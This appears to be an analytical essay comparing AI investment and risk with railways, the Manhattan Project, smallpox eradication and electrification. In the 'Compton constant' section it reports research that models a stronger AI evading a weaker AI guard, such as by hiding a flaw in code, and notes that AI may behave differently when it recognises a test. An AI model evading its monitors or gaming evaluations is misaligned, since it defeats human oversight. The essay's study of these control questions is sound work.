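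Van Nieuwerburgh expects companies to complete 183 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2032. If those data centers ran constantly, they would use more electricity than all American homes use now. He expects another 117 gigawatts or so after 2032, and according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026), he assumes companies will never finish a further 227. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the first 183 would cost $7.5 trillion. Most of the remaining $2.8 trillion is presumably for work done before 2033 on sites that open later.

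The projection is quite sensitive to such choices. In a March draft of the same paper, Van Nieuwerburgh simply scaled the campus price to 200 gigawatts, spread the resulting $8.2 trillion over eight years, and assumed that GDP would grow by 5% a year before inflation. The result was 2.8% of GDP. Six months later his total was a quarter higher, although he expected slightly less capacity by 2032.

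By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, AI spending would exceed that of every earlier American infrastructure boom as a share of GDP. The September version puts railways at 2.24% of GDP a year from 1870 to 1890, and the telecommunications boom of 1996 to 2003 at 1.10%. The March draft gives 1.6% for the interstate highways and 1.1% for electrification. But EconoTimes reports that he has acknowledged assembling the historical numbers on different bases, and that the railway figure may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock.

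That omission could determine whether AI or the railways come out larger. About two-thirds of the AI total is computing equipment, which is more like locomotives than track. Spending on buildings and power supply alone is about 1.2% of GDP, roughly half the railway figure. AI chips also become obsolete much sooner than track does, so companies will have to repeat much of their AI spending just to maintain the capacity they have.

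The comparison with the state projects is also imperfect. Their totals cover whole programs, including operating costs, while the AI figure covers only capital expenditure, meaning spending on lasting assets. It therefore leaves out researchers' salaries and electricity bills.

### What companies have spent so far

Actual spending is growing very fast but remains well below the projected average. In *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, a study for Epoch AI, Juniewicz (2026) estimates that AI data centers and their equipment accounted for about 0.8% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. Investment in all computing infrastructure was about 1.5% of GDP, compared with an average of 0.7% from 2015 to 2022.

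The companies' own accounts show higher spending. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft reported $130.65 billion of capital expenditure in the same quarter, 71% more than a year earlier, according to West's (2026) testimony to the US Senate's banking committee. That is nearly as much as the whole Apollo program would cost at today's prices. The four companies planned to spend about $700 billion over the year. With Oracle included, Van Nieuwerburgh counts about $97 billion in 2020, over $400 billion in 2025 and a projected $800 billion or more in 2026.

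Spending would still have to rise a long way to match the Brookings projection. If the first two years, 2025 and 2026, average 2% of GDP, which is generous by Juniewicz's measure, the other six would have to average about 4.2%, close to the railway peak just before the crash of 1873.

| Undertaking | Period | Kind of figure | Share of US GDP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1946 | Peak year | 0.4% | Congressional Research Service |
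| Apollo | 1960–1973 | Peak year | 0.4% | Congressional Research Service |
| Telecommunications | 1996–2003 | Yearly average | 1.1% | EconoTimes |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | Yearly average | 1.1% | Van Nieuwerburgh |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | Yearly average | 1.6% | Van Nieuwerburgh |
| Railways | 1870s and 1880s | Yearly average | About 2.5% | Ahamed |
| Railways | Early 1870s | Peak | Nearly 5% | Ahamed |
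| AI, actual | First quarter of 2026 | One quarter | About 0.8% | Juniewicz |
| AI, projected | 2025–2032 | Yearly average | 3.63% | Van Nieuwerburgh |

### Why estimates for AI differ so much

Published estimates of AI spending range from below 1% of GDP to above 3%, mostly because they measure different things. In the first quarter of 2026, for example, the four companies reported $130.65 billion, which at a yearly rate is about 1.6% of GDP, twice Juniewicz's figure of 0.8% for the same quarter.

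Part of the gap arises because the companies also build abroad. Epoch AI assumes that about 70% of such spending takes place in the United States, which would reduce the 1.6% to about 1.1%. The companies also buy things that have little to do with AI. To exclude ordinary computing, Epoch AI extends the 2015–2022 trend in spending on computers to the present and attributes only the excess to AI. This method is reasonable but rough. It underestimates AI spending if businesses have cut their other computer purchases to pay for AI, and overestimates it if those purchases have grown faster than the old trend.

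Broader definitions give higher shares. The energy analyst Nat Bullard puts technology companies' infrastructure spending at about 2% of GDP for 2025, according to Energy Central's *Nat Bullard's annual "State of Decarbonization" report reveals a massive capex peak*. Ahamed gets 2% to 3% by counting the $800 billion to $1 trillion that the big companies and AI start-ups are likely to spend in each of the next few years. The 3.63% figure is higher still because it is a forecast to 2032, and most of that money is still unspent.

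Even the price of a single data center depends on what it includes. Meta's Hyperion project will have about two gigawatts of capacity, and the March draft of the Brookings paper puts its cost at around $30 billion. By the draft's own benchmark, two gigawatts should cost $82 billion with computers and $26 billion without them, so the announced price probably leaves out most of the chips. Economists who lack data on equipment have to assume a ratio of equipment to construction costs. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) assumes three to one, while the ratio for Van Nieuwerburgh's typical campus is about two and a half to one.

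GDP counts only what a country produces, so imported equipment adds to investment without adding to GDP. When a company installs $1 billion of foreign-made chips in Virginia, US investment rises by $1 billion, but statisticians subtract the same amount as imports. Investment equal to 3.63% of GDP therefore does not make the economy 3.63% larger. The Kansas City Fed's *Has the Investment Boom Expanded U.S. Productive Capacity?* reports that where AI construction strains American suppliers most, it has so far raised prices and imports rather than broadly expanding domestic capacity.

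### What spending can and cannot show

High spending is evidence that investors expect high profits. It is also some evidence that people who say AI will transform the economy mean it, because they are risking hundreds of billions of dollars on it. The economists Wachter and Wachter use AI companies' investment to infer how large a productivity boom the companies expect. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* summarizes their estimates, in which spending by the five largest spenders reaches $1.09 trillion in 2027, about 19% of all private fixed investment in the United States.

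But a company may invest heavily because it is afraid of losing to a rival. Ahamed argues that technology companies may well know they are overinvesting as a group, but each has a strong reason to continue because the winners stand to gain so much. Companies are also borrowing a larger share of the money they invest. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five big companies' capital expenditure to exceed their combined operating cash flow in 2026 for the first time. They increasingly rely on leases, joint ventures and private lenders, which makes it harder to see who would bear the losses if demand fell short.

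Investors' profits are also a poor guide to how much good a technology does. Many people who bought railway bonds before 1873 lost money on a network that later enriched the country. Investors can also profit from a product that harms people who never bought it.

A market could price AI companies sensibly and still reveal almost nothing about existential risk, because the worst outcomes hardly affect investors' calculations. Suppose a company's AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The company would earn nothing in that case, so the risk lowers its expected profit by 10%, a figure that doesn't account for other people's deaths. An optimistic investor could easily accept that reduction.

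A project's cost is a poor guide to its consequences, and the atomic bomb is the clearest example. The Manhattan Project cost less than a quarter as much as Apollo, and it gave governments a weapon that can destroy a city in seconds. The United States spent $118 billion (again in 2008 dollars) on energy research between 1974 and 2008, almost as much as on the bomb and the Moon landings together, but that research changed the world far less than the bomb did. Low cost can even make a dangerous technology worse, because many more governments can afford a $22 billion weapon than a $10 trillion one.

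AI is the most expensive of these projects in dollars, and may eventually be the most expensive as a share of GDP. The spending is good evidence that a financial crash would be serious, but very weak evidence about whether AI will cure diseases or escape human control.

### Threat, goal and customer

The Congressional Research Service made its comparison because some policymakers wanted an energy research program modeled on the Manhattan Project. Besides funding, it compared the programs by the threat that prompted them, the clarity of their goals, and the customer for the result. By these three criteria, AI has little in common with the two projects people most often compare it to.

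The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program were both responses to a foreign rival. American scientists feared that Germany was building an atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first human into space. AI developers also worry about rivals, including other companies and autocratic governments. Unusually, many AI developers also consider their own product a threat.

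The Manhattan Project and Apollo also each had a single goal that was easy to check. Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, such as making energy cheap and protecting the environment. AI companies likewise want systems that are powerful, profitable and safe, and the fastest way to achieve one of these goals may set back another. They also have no agreed definition of AGI to aim for.

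The difference in customers may matter most in practice. The US government was the only customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket, so neither had to make a profit. In 1944, congressional leaders gave the Manhattan Project essentially unlimited funding while knowing almost nothing about it, and its final cost was about 15 times the original estimate. AI companies, by contrast, have to sell to businesses and households and keep persuading lenders that those sales will come.

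Energy research again offers the closer parallel. In the 1980s the US government backed the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which supported large fuel projects that private companies considered too uncertain. It closed in 1986, partly because energy had become cheaper. AI development is far larger and mostly privately funded, but a fall in expected revenue could similarly halt construction, even if the companies were close to a breakthrough. Success would give them no obvious reason to stop, because a company that builds a profitable system has good reason to borrow more and build a stronger one. By contrast, the Manhattan Project had served its purpose when Japan surrendered, and Apollo's spending peaked three years before the first landing.

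## The Manhattan Project and smallpox eradication as comparisons

The Manhattan Project achieved its goal in 1945, but the weapon it produced still endangers the world. Smallpox eradication cost far less and ended a disease that had killed hundreds of millions of people. Both projects had effects far out of proportion to their budgets, so those effects are a better test of claims about AI than spending is. People who fear a catastrophe usually compare AI to the bomb, while smallpox eradication shows how much good a project can do when almost everyone benefits.

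### Could the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to make more nitrogen fuse, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train east to discuss this with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), they talked at Compton's vacation home in Michigan and concluded that the question needed experiments.

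Hans Bethe, who became head of theory at Los Alamos, soon calculated that ignition was extremely unlikely. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller gave the fullest version of the argument in LA-602, a report they wrote in 1946, the year after Trinity, the first bomb test.

A nuclear fire can spread only if newly heated air gains energy faster than it loses it. The air gains energy from fusion, but nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only when extreme heat drives them together. The air loses energy through radiation. Fast nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which give off X-rays, and the X-rays escape because air is largely transparent to them.

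The three physicists divided the loss by the gain and called the result the "safety factor". If it stays above one, the fire dies out. They deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming, in one calculation, that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch. Even so, the safety factor's lowest value was about 1.6, at more than 100 billion degrees, according to Wiescher in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*.

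No bomb could heat air to the temperature at which the safety margin narrows to a factor of 1.6. Wiescher and Langanke estimate that explosions heat air to a few million degrees. The fire would also have to start in a large ball of hot air, because energetic particles escape from a small one before they can heat it. LA-602 puts the minimum radius at 57 meters. Heating that much air to the dangerous temperature would take all the energy from splitting every atom in about 1,500 tonnes of uranium or plutonium, compared with the roughly one kilogram split in the Trinity bomb.

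The weak point was the data, because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. LA-602 ends by recommending further work for that reason. Measurements began only after 1952, when the government opened a new accelerator at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. It did not tell the experimenters why it wanted the measurements. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the most pessimistic assumption in LA-602. In a 1991 interview that Horgan reproduces in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said that at the time of the test, years before these measurements, he had been completely certain that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. He had worried only that a part he had helped design might fail.

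Physicists of the same generation made serious mistakes. In 1954 American weapon designers overlooked a reaction in the lithium fuel of a hydrogen bomb, and the test, Castle Bravo, released about 15 megatons instead of the expected six. Its fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. An error of that size could have eliminated a safety factor of 1.6, but a bomb with less than a millionth of the necessary energy would still have fallen far short.

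### Three chances in a million

The public learned of the worry in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published a magazine article based on a conversation with Compton. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about "three in one million". Calculations then showed a slightly lower chance, and the project continued.

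This figure is doubtful because it comes from a magazine article published 14 years after the test, and LA-602 contains no such probability, only a comparison of energy gains and losses. Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that ignition was "simply impossible". He had been a little more cautious soon after the war, when, according to Time, he told a Senate committee that it seemed "extremely unlikely". Later writers have also changed the number. Horgan, for example, gives one in three million, which is a ninth of three in one million.

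The figure still indicates how much risk one of the project's leaders might have accepted. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so the expected number of deaths is 0.000003 × 2.3 billion, or about 7,000. At a risk of one in three million, it would be about 770. The Second World War killed 7,000 people every five or six hours on average. Someone who counted only expected deaths among people then alive could therefore have accepted a much higher risk to end the war a week earlier.

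Compton seems to have thought differently. Buck quotes him as saying that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. That fits Parfit's view of extinction. If we count 10,000 trillion possible future people, a three-in-a-million chance of extinction is an expected loss of 30 billion lives.

### A "Compton constant" for AI

In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked AI companies to make a similar calculation before they release superintelligence. With three students, he proposed a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that Tegmark's estimate was 90%. He hoped that if several companies published their estimates, governments would find the political will to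 agree on safety rules.

The paper behind this proposal treats supervision as a game between a weaker AI system, which acts as a guard, and a stronger one that tries to get past it. Tegmark and his students studied four such games, including one in which the stronger system hides a flaw in computer code. They estimated how often supervision would succeed if the stronger system were 400 rating points ahead, which corresponds to ten-to-one odds in chess. With a chain of guards, each supervising a slightly stronger one, they estimated that supervision would succeed about 52% of the time in a debating game and 9% to 14% of the time in the other three.

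These results are a reason to distrust one method of control, but they cannot settle the question as LA-602 did. The physicists knew which reaction to fear and which laws governed it, so they could assume the worst at every step and still get a reassuring answer. With AI, the answer depends almost entirely on whether one assumes that the system wants to obey, or that it wants to escape and is far stronger than its guards. An AI system may also recognize a test and change its behavior, a problem the physicists did not face with nitrogen.

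The name "constant" is also misleading because the chance of losing control of AI, unlike the chance of igniting the atmosphere, depends on politics, how carefully companies work, and how much time they have. An estimate of 90% could lead people to take precautions that lower the chance.

Even low estimates of the risk from AI are far above Compton's supposed limit of three in a million. Ord's estimate of about one in ten this century is more than 30,000 times higher, and a risk of one in a thousand would be more than 300 times higher. Almost nobody who takes the danger seriously claims to have shown that it is below that limit. It is harder to decide whether the limit should be so strict for a technology that might also save a great many lives. Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to a risky operation suggests that it should not.

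*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) responds with a different comparison, in which a taxi driver offers to jump a rising drawbridge, saving five minutes but carrying a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. A sensible passenger would refuse. The benefits of AI could be much larger than five minutes saved, but the example also shows why consent matters. The taxi driver at least asks the passengers, whereas the physicists of 1945 could not ask 2.3 billion people about a secret weapon, and no AI company has asked the eight billion people alive now.

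### The scientists who objected

The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany, but Germany had mostly given up on building a bomb by 1942. The Americans did not know this and kept going. By 1944 many of the project's scientists feared a postwar arms race more than a German bomb (Byers 2002). Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos late that year after learning that there was no German bomb to deter. Nearly everyone else stayed, and the Trinity test took place ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

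Some of those who stayed tried to change how the government would use the weapon. In June 1945 a committee in Chicago under James Franck warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and recommended a public demonstration instead. Szilard collected about 70 signatures on a petition in July, but it did not reach President Truman before the attack on Hiroshima. The scientists also disagreed among themselves, and a panel that included Oppenheimer and Compton told the government that its members could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

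An opinion article, Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026), argues that scientists have considerable influence and therefore serious moral responsibility. Szilard's career only partly supports this. He helped start the project by drafting the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs, but he could not stop the government from using the bomb. Scientists had the most influence while the government still needed their ideas, and much less once it had a working weapon.

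Szilard had also tried to slow the technology down early on by persuading physicists to keep their fission research secret. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that look for lessons in nuclear history, and they disagree about secrecy. One credits Szilard with limited or ambiguous success. In another, Ord points out that Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project despite its tight security. He concludes that AI developers should not put off safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, because rivals would probably be close behind and leave them little time.

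### The Baruch Plan

For a few years after 1945, governments discussed ideas that would normally seem hopelessly naive. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international body control the world's uranium and run all dangerous nuclear work. Under his plan, no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of countries that broke the rules, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

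The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. To the Soviets, the American plan looked like a way to preserve an American advantage. Soviet territory would be open to inspectors while the United States kept its weapons, and American scientists would still know how to build more if the agreement collapsed. The United States also tested two bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks. The plan had failed by the end of the year.

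A fairer plan might have failed too. In August 1945, Stalin ordered a crash program to build a bomb, and his spies had already obtained detailed information from Los Alamos. Other explanations for the failure in the studies Hatz reviewed include the growing Cold War, American domestic politics, excessive secrecy, and both governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty. Still, Oppenheimer believed the best opportunity had come very early. Asked in 1965 about talks to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, he said they were "twenty years too late" and should have begun the day after Trinity, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

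### The arms race and its near misses

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. In 1961 it set off a 50-megaton hydrogen bomb, about 2,000 times as powerful as the Trinity bomb. The world's stockpile peaked at around 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, and nine countries now have about 12,000 between them.

People came close to using nuclear weapons by mistake several times. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and a senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In 1979 American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because training data had got into the live system. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the officer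 on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm without being sure it was one.

Nobody knows how close any of these incidents came to nuclear war, and the absence of one since then doesn't show that the risk was small. If the yearly chance of nuclear war had been 1% ever since both superpowers had the bomb, the world would have had a 46% chance of avoiding one for the 77 years from 1949 to 2026. If the yearly chance had been 0.1%, the world would have had a 93% chance, which is only about twice as high.

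Governments eventually brought part of the danger under control. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, while the other members promised not to build any. President Kennedy had feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, so a total of nine is a real achievement. According to one study that Hatz reviews, the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. By then each superpower already had thousands of warheads.

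The history of nuclear weapons suggests that countries can govern a dangerous technology after it exists, but that they will probably start late and protect the advantages of those who already have it. Nuclear weapons were also easier to control because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make, and inspectors can look for the factories. AI software is much easier to copy. Several current proposals for AI agreements rely on advanced chips, the closest equivalent to uranium, but chips give off no radiation and can also run harmless programs. If an AI system escaped control altogether, countries might have no later chance to negotiate.

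### How smallpox ended

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the 20th century, more than all of that century's wars by most estimates. In 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign to eradicate it, the disease still infected 10 to 15 million people a year and killed about two million. The last person to catch it naturally was a hospital cook in Somalia in October 1977. The WHO declared the world free of smallpox in 1980.

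The campaign cost about $300 million, and the affected countries paid around two-thirds of it. That is roughly $2 billion at today's prices, about one-sixteenth of what the Manhattan Project cost. If smallpox had kept killing two million people a year, it would have killed more than 90 million since 1980, so the campaign cost a little over $20 per life saved. The number depends on how much ordinary vaccination would have reduced deaths anyway, but few public projects have achieved comparable results for the money.

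Smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate. It infected only humans, so it could not spread back from animals. Nearly everyone who caught it developed an obvious rash, which let health workers find cases without laboratory tests. A single dose of vaccine gave long protection, the freeze-dried version survived tropical heat, and a cheap forked needle made it simple to give. Health workers also learned that they could stop the virus from spreading without vaccinating everybody, by finding each outbreak quickly and vaccinating the people around it.

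Cooperation between the superpowers also helped. The Soviet Union proposed global eradication in 1958 and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and an American doctor, D. A. Henderson, led the intensified campaign. Neither superpower lost anything if the other succeeded, because each country was safer when its neighbors were also free of smallpox. Even so, the WHO's member states approved the budget in 1966 by only two votes.

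Smallpox eradication is an encouraging precedent for people who hope that AI will benefit everyone, and it gives them a standard to meet. About 62 million people die each year. AI would match the yearly benefit of smallpox eradication if it prevented around 3% of those deaths. Preventing that many does not require superintelligence or an end to aging. A technology that cured several major diseases would far exceed that benefit.

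The smallpox vaccine dates from 1796, but the disease survived for another 181 years. Ending it depended mostly on organization, including money, transport, reliable reporting, and governments willing to let health workers in. AI might discover a vaccine quickly and still leave most of that work undone. Other eradication campaigns have been much harder. In 1969, the WHO gave up on its first attempt to eradicate malaria. The campaign against polio began in 1988 and has cost more than $20 billion, but it has not yet eradicated the disease.

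The smallpox campaign also had little potential to make things worse. If it had failed, the world would have been left with a disease it already had. AI developers hope for larger benefits but accept a much larger possible loss, so the success of smallpox eradication is not evidence that their gamble is worth taking. Eradication still left some danger. The Soviet Union secretly produced smallpox as a weapon while it was helping to eradicate the disease, and most people born since 1980 have no immunity. In 2017 Canadian researchers revealed that they had rebuilt a related virus, horsepox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000.

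### Is AI a new Manhattan Project?

American officials have mostly preferred the Manhattan Project as their model. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, with long-term government contracts and funding for leading AI companies. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*.

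The Genesis Mission followed in November 2025. President Trump's executive order calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (quoted on the blog Moon of Alabama, 2025). The Department of Energy, whose national laboratories grew out of the original project, is to connect government supercomputers and scientific data so that AI can speed up research. This aim of using AI for science is much more modest than the commission's proposal to be the first to build AGI.

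The Manhattan Project is a good comparison in some ways. As in 1942, scientists expect a technology that could change the balance of military power, some of them fear it could destroy humanity, and a rival country might get it first. If the government thinks AI will be that important, leaving it to private companies seems odd. A state project could also guard its secrets better and pause for safety tests without losing customers.

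Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, think a Manhattan Project for AI would be dangerous. Their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that such a project assumes rivals will accept either permanent inferiority or the risk of extinction without trying to prevent it. The original Manhattan Project could rely on secrecy, at least for a while. A giant data center is much harder to hide, so China would have time and a strong motive to sabotage it. The three expect countries to deter each other through the threat of sabotage, which they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*).

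The idea of deterring dangerous AI projects by threatening to attack them also comes from nuclear history, and it has its own weaknesses. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a rival would have to guess when an AI project had become dangerous enough to attack. If it guessed wrong, it might start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison useful on one point. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, and the head of an AI company can make a decision that affects millions of people with even less outside control. But a nuclear weapon does its damage when a government launches it, while the worst harm from an AI model may come after its public release, from strangers who use it to design a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Rules about who can make such decisions cover only a small part of that problem.

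Other critics object to the political effect of the comparison. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that the comparison makes any limit on AI companies look unpatriotic, like trying to block the Manhattan Project in wartime. ZNetwork's *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* treats the original project as a warning about secrecy and nationalism rather than a model. Hatz is less critical of the comparison. She accepts that AI differs from the bomb in many ways, above all because it is a general-purpose technology that private companies control, but she thinks the differences can be instructive. For example, knowing why inspections worked for uranium helps show why they might not work for software.

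The historian Adam Tooze (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Against historic normalization*, where he argues that people choose historical comparisons that comfort them. They know that the nuclear arms race ended without a nuclear war, so comparing AI to it suggests that AI development will end well too. The near misses support his point, because the people who lived through them didn't know that war would be avoided.

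Tooze also thinks the comparison hides who is building AI and why. Los Alamos had government scientists who worried about what they were making, while AI runs on what he calls "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering". He cites a colleague's observation that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Cancelling the AI boom very likely would, so investors, lenders and politicians have a reason to keep it going whatever the scientists advise.

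He is right about the difference, although money put some pressure on the Manhattan Project too. Szilard recalled that when he urged restraint in May 1945, James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, asked how Congress would fund more atomic research if it saw no results for the $2 billion already spent. That was a worry for a few officials in Washington, whereas an AI company that wanted to stop today would have to justify the decision to its shareholders and creditors.

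## What the Industrial Revolution and electricity show about technological change

The Manhattan Project produced a bomb in about three years, and the WHO's intensified campaign ended smallpox in ten. The Industrial Revolution, which began in Britain in the second half of the 18th century, took generations but changed daily life more than either. Transformative AI is, by definition, AI with an effect at least comparable to that. Economic historians have measured how much the Industrial Revolution changed, how long that took and who gained first, and have studied electricity in much the same way.

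### How large the change was, and how late

Average income worldwide rose from about $1,100 a year in 1820 to about $15,000 in 2018, at 2011 prices, according to the Maddison Project, which compiles historical estimates of national income. Global life expectancy was around 29 years in 1800 and is about 73 now, largely because far fewer children die. Machines were only part of the cause. Vaccines and clean water account for much of the gain in life expectancy, but providing them to most people required richer economies.

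Very little of this improvement came early. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimates in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020) that British output per worker was only 25% higher in 1830 than in 1770. At 2% annual growth, that increase would take 11 years. Life expectancy in England was about 40 in the 1820s and still only about 41 around 1870, partly because the new industrial cities were unhealthy. Anyone who judged the Industrial Revolution by its first 60 years would have badly underrated it. The same could be true of AI, although a minor technology would also have small early effects.

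### Why steam took 80 years

In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) calculated how much steam added to British productivity after James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769. Steam could raise output per worker by giving each worker more engine power, or by making that power cheaper. Between 1870 and 1910, for example, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.90 to £4.00 at constant prices. Britain's factories and mines were using about 9.7 million horsepower by 1910, so they saved about £38 million a year, or 1.84% of GDP. Over 40 years, that is about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

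Steam added very little to British productivity at first. Stationary engines and railways together added 0.01 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1760 and 1800, and 0.02 points between 1800 and 1830, which made the average worker only about 1% more productive over those 70 years. Steam's contribution peaked at 0.41 points a year between 1850 and 1870, roughly 80 years after Watt's patent.

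The first steam engines were too expensive to run. An engine from before Watt's time burned 30 pounds of coal to do work that took Watt's engine 12.5 pounds, a mid-19th-century engine five, and an early 20th-century engine two. Water power was often cheaper, and steam did not match it as a source of power in Britain until 1830. High-pressure engines used much less coal, but they needed stronger boilers, which became economical for textile mills only in the 1840s. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services used hardly any.

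These figures leave out indirect benefits, such as the gains from concentrating factories in large cities. Crafts thinks most of those benefits came after 1850, so including them would make the delay look longer. He also finds that later technologies boosted growth sooner. Electricity's main boost to American growth came about 40 years after the first commercial power stations. Computers and telecommunications added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever added in Britain.

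### Why electric motors took 40

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machines (Pethokoukis, 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*). The economic historian Paul David, whose work the essay discusses, attributed the delay to factories having been designed around steam and water.

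*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a factory ran on steam or water power. One steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a room or the entire factory.

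At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and changed nothing else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old belts and shafts. Later, factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. The big gains came when they gave every machine its own motor, because they could then remove the shafts and arrange the machines in the order the work was done. Buildings no longer had to support heavy equipment overhead, so they could be lighter and have a single floor. Workers could also alter one section without stopping the others.

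Electrification's productivity gains were large once they came. For about three decades, American manufacturers' output per unit of labor and capital had grown by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, according to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003). Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups. Over the same decade, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80%.

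Owners had good reasons to wait. Scrapping a serviceable factory to install motors was unprofitable, and power from utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914. David and Wright also point to causes that had little to do with electricity. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages rose by 50% to 70% relative to other prices, which gave employers a strong reason to use labor more efficiently. The 40-year delay was therefore partly due to circumstances particular to the United States at the time, and it could be shorter for a different country or technology.

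A company that gives every employee a chatbot but keeps the same departments, approvals and meetings resembles the mill at Taftville. If the comparison holds, most of AI's economic benefits will come only after companies reorganize around it.

### Who paid for the transition

Early in the Industrial Revolution, British workers' pay grew more slowly than their productivity. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) reports that between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, but real wages, which are adjusted for the cost of living, rose by only 12%. A worker who started at 15 in 1780 would have been 75 by 1840. Allen named the pause after Friedrich Engels, who published a famous account of the misery of English workers in 1845, just as it was ending. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% compared with 90%.

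Allen thinks industrialization itself caused the pause in wage growth. New technology increased the demand for machines and buildings, which made them more profitable to own. The rate of profit rose from about 10% to more than 20%, and profits grew from about a fifth of national income to more than two-fifths. Owners invested much of these profits in more machines. By the middle of the nineteenth century, they had built enough capital to make full use of the new technology, and wages began to rise with output. Other historians put more weight on bad luck and bad policy, including poor harvests, the Napoleonic Wars, and tariffs that kept bread expensive until 1846.

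The size of the pause is disputed. The economic historian Gregory Clark estimates that real earnings rose by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, which would mean there was hardly a pause. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf put the rise at 35%. Allen finds Clark's figures unconvincing, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either alternative.

Crafts nevertheless thinks Allen overstates the problem. Using Allen's wage data but newer estimates of output, he finds that output per worker rose by 44% and real earnings by 27% between 1770 and 1840. He also doubts that capitalists took a growing share of income from workers. Workers' living standards depend on the prices of what they buy, such as bread and housing, but their share of national income depends on the prices of what they produce. British goods such as cotton cloth became much cheaper, so the same wages represented more output even though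 they did not buy much more food. Relative to the prices of what workers produced, pay rose by 40%, almost as much as output per worker, and labor's share of income stayed near 60%. Capital owners gained mostly at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22% in 1770 to 8.5% in 1860.

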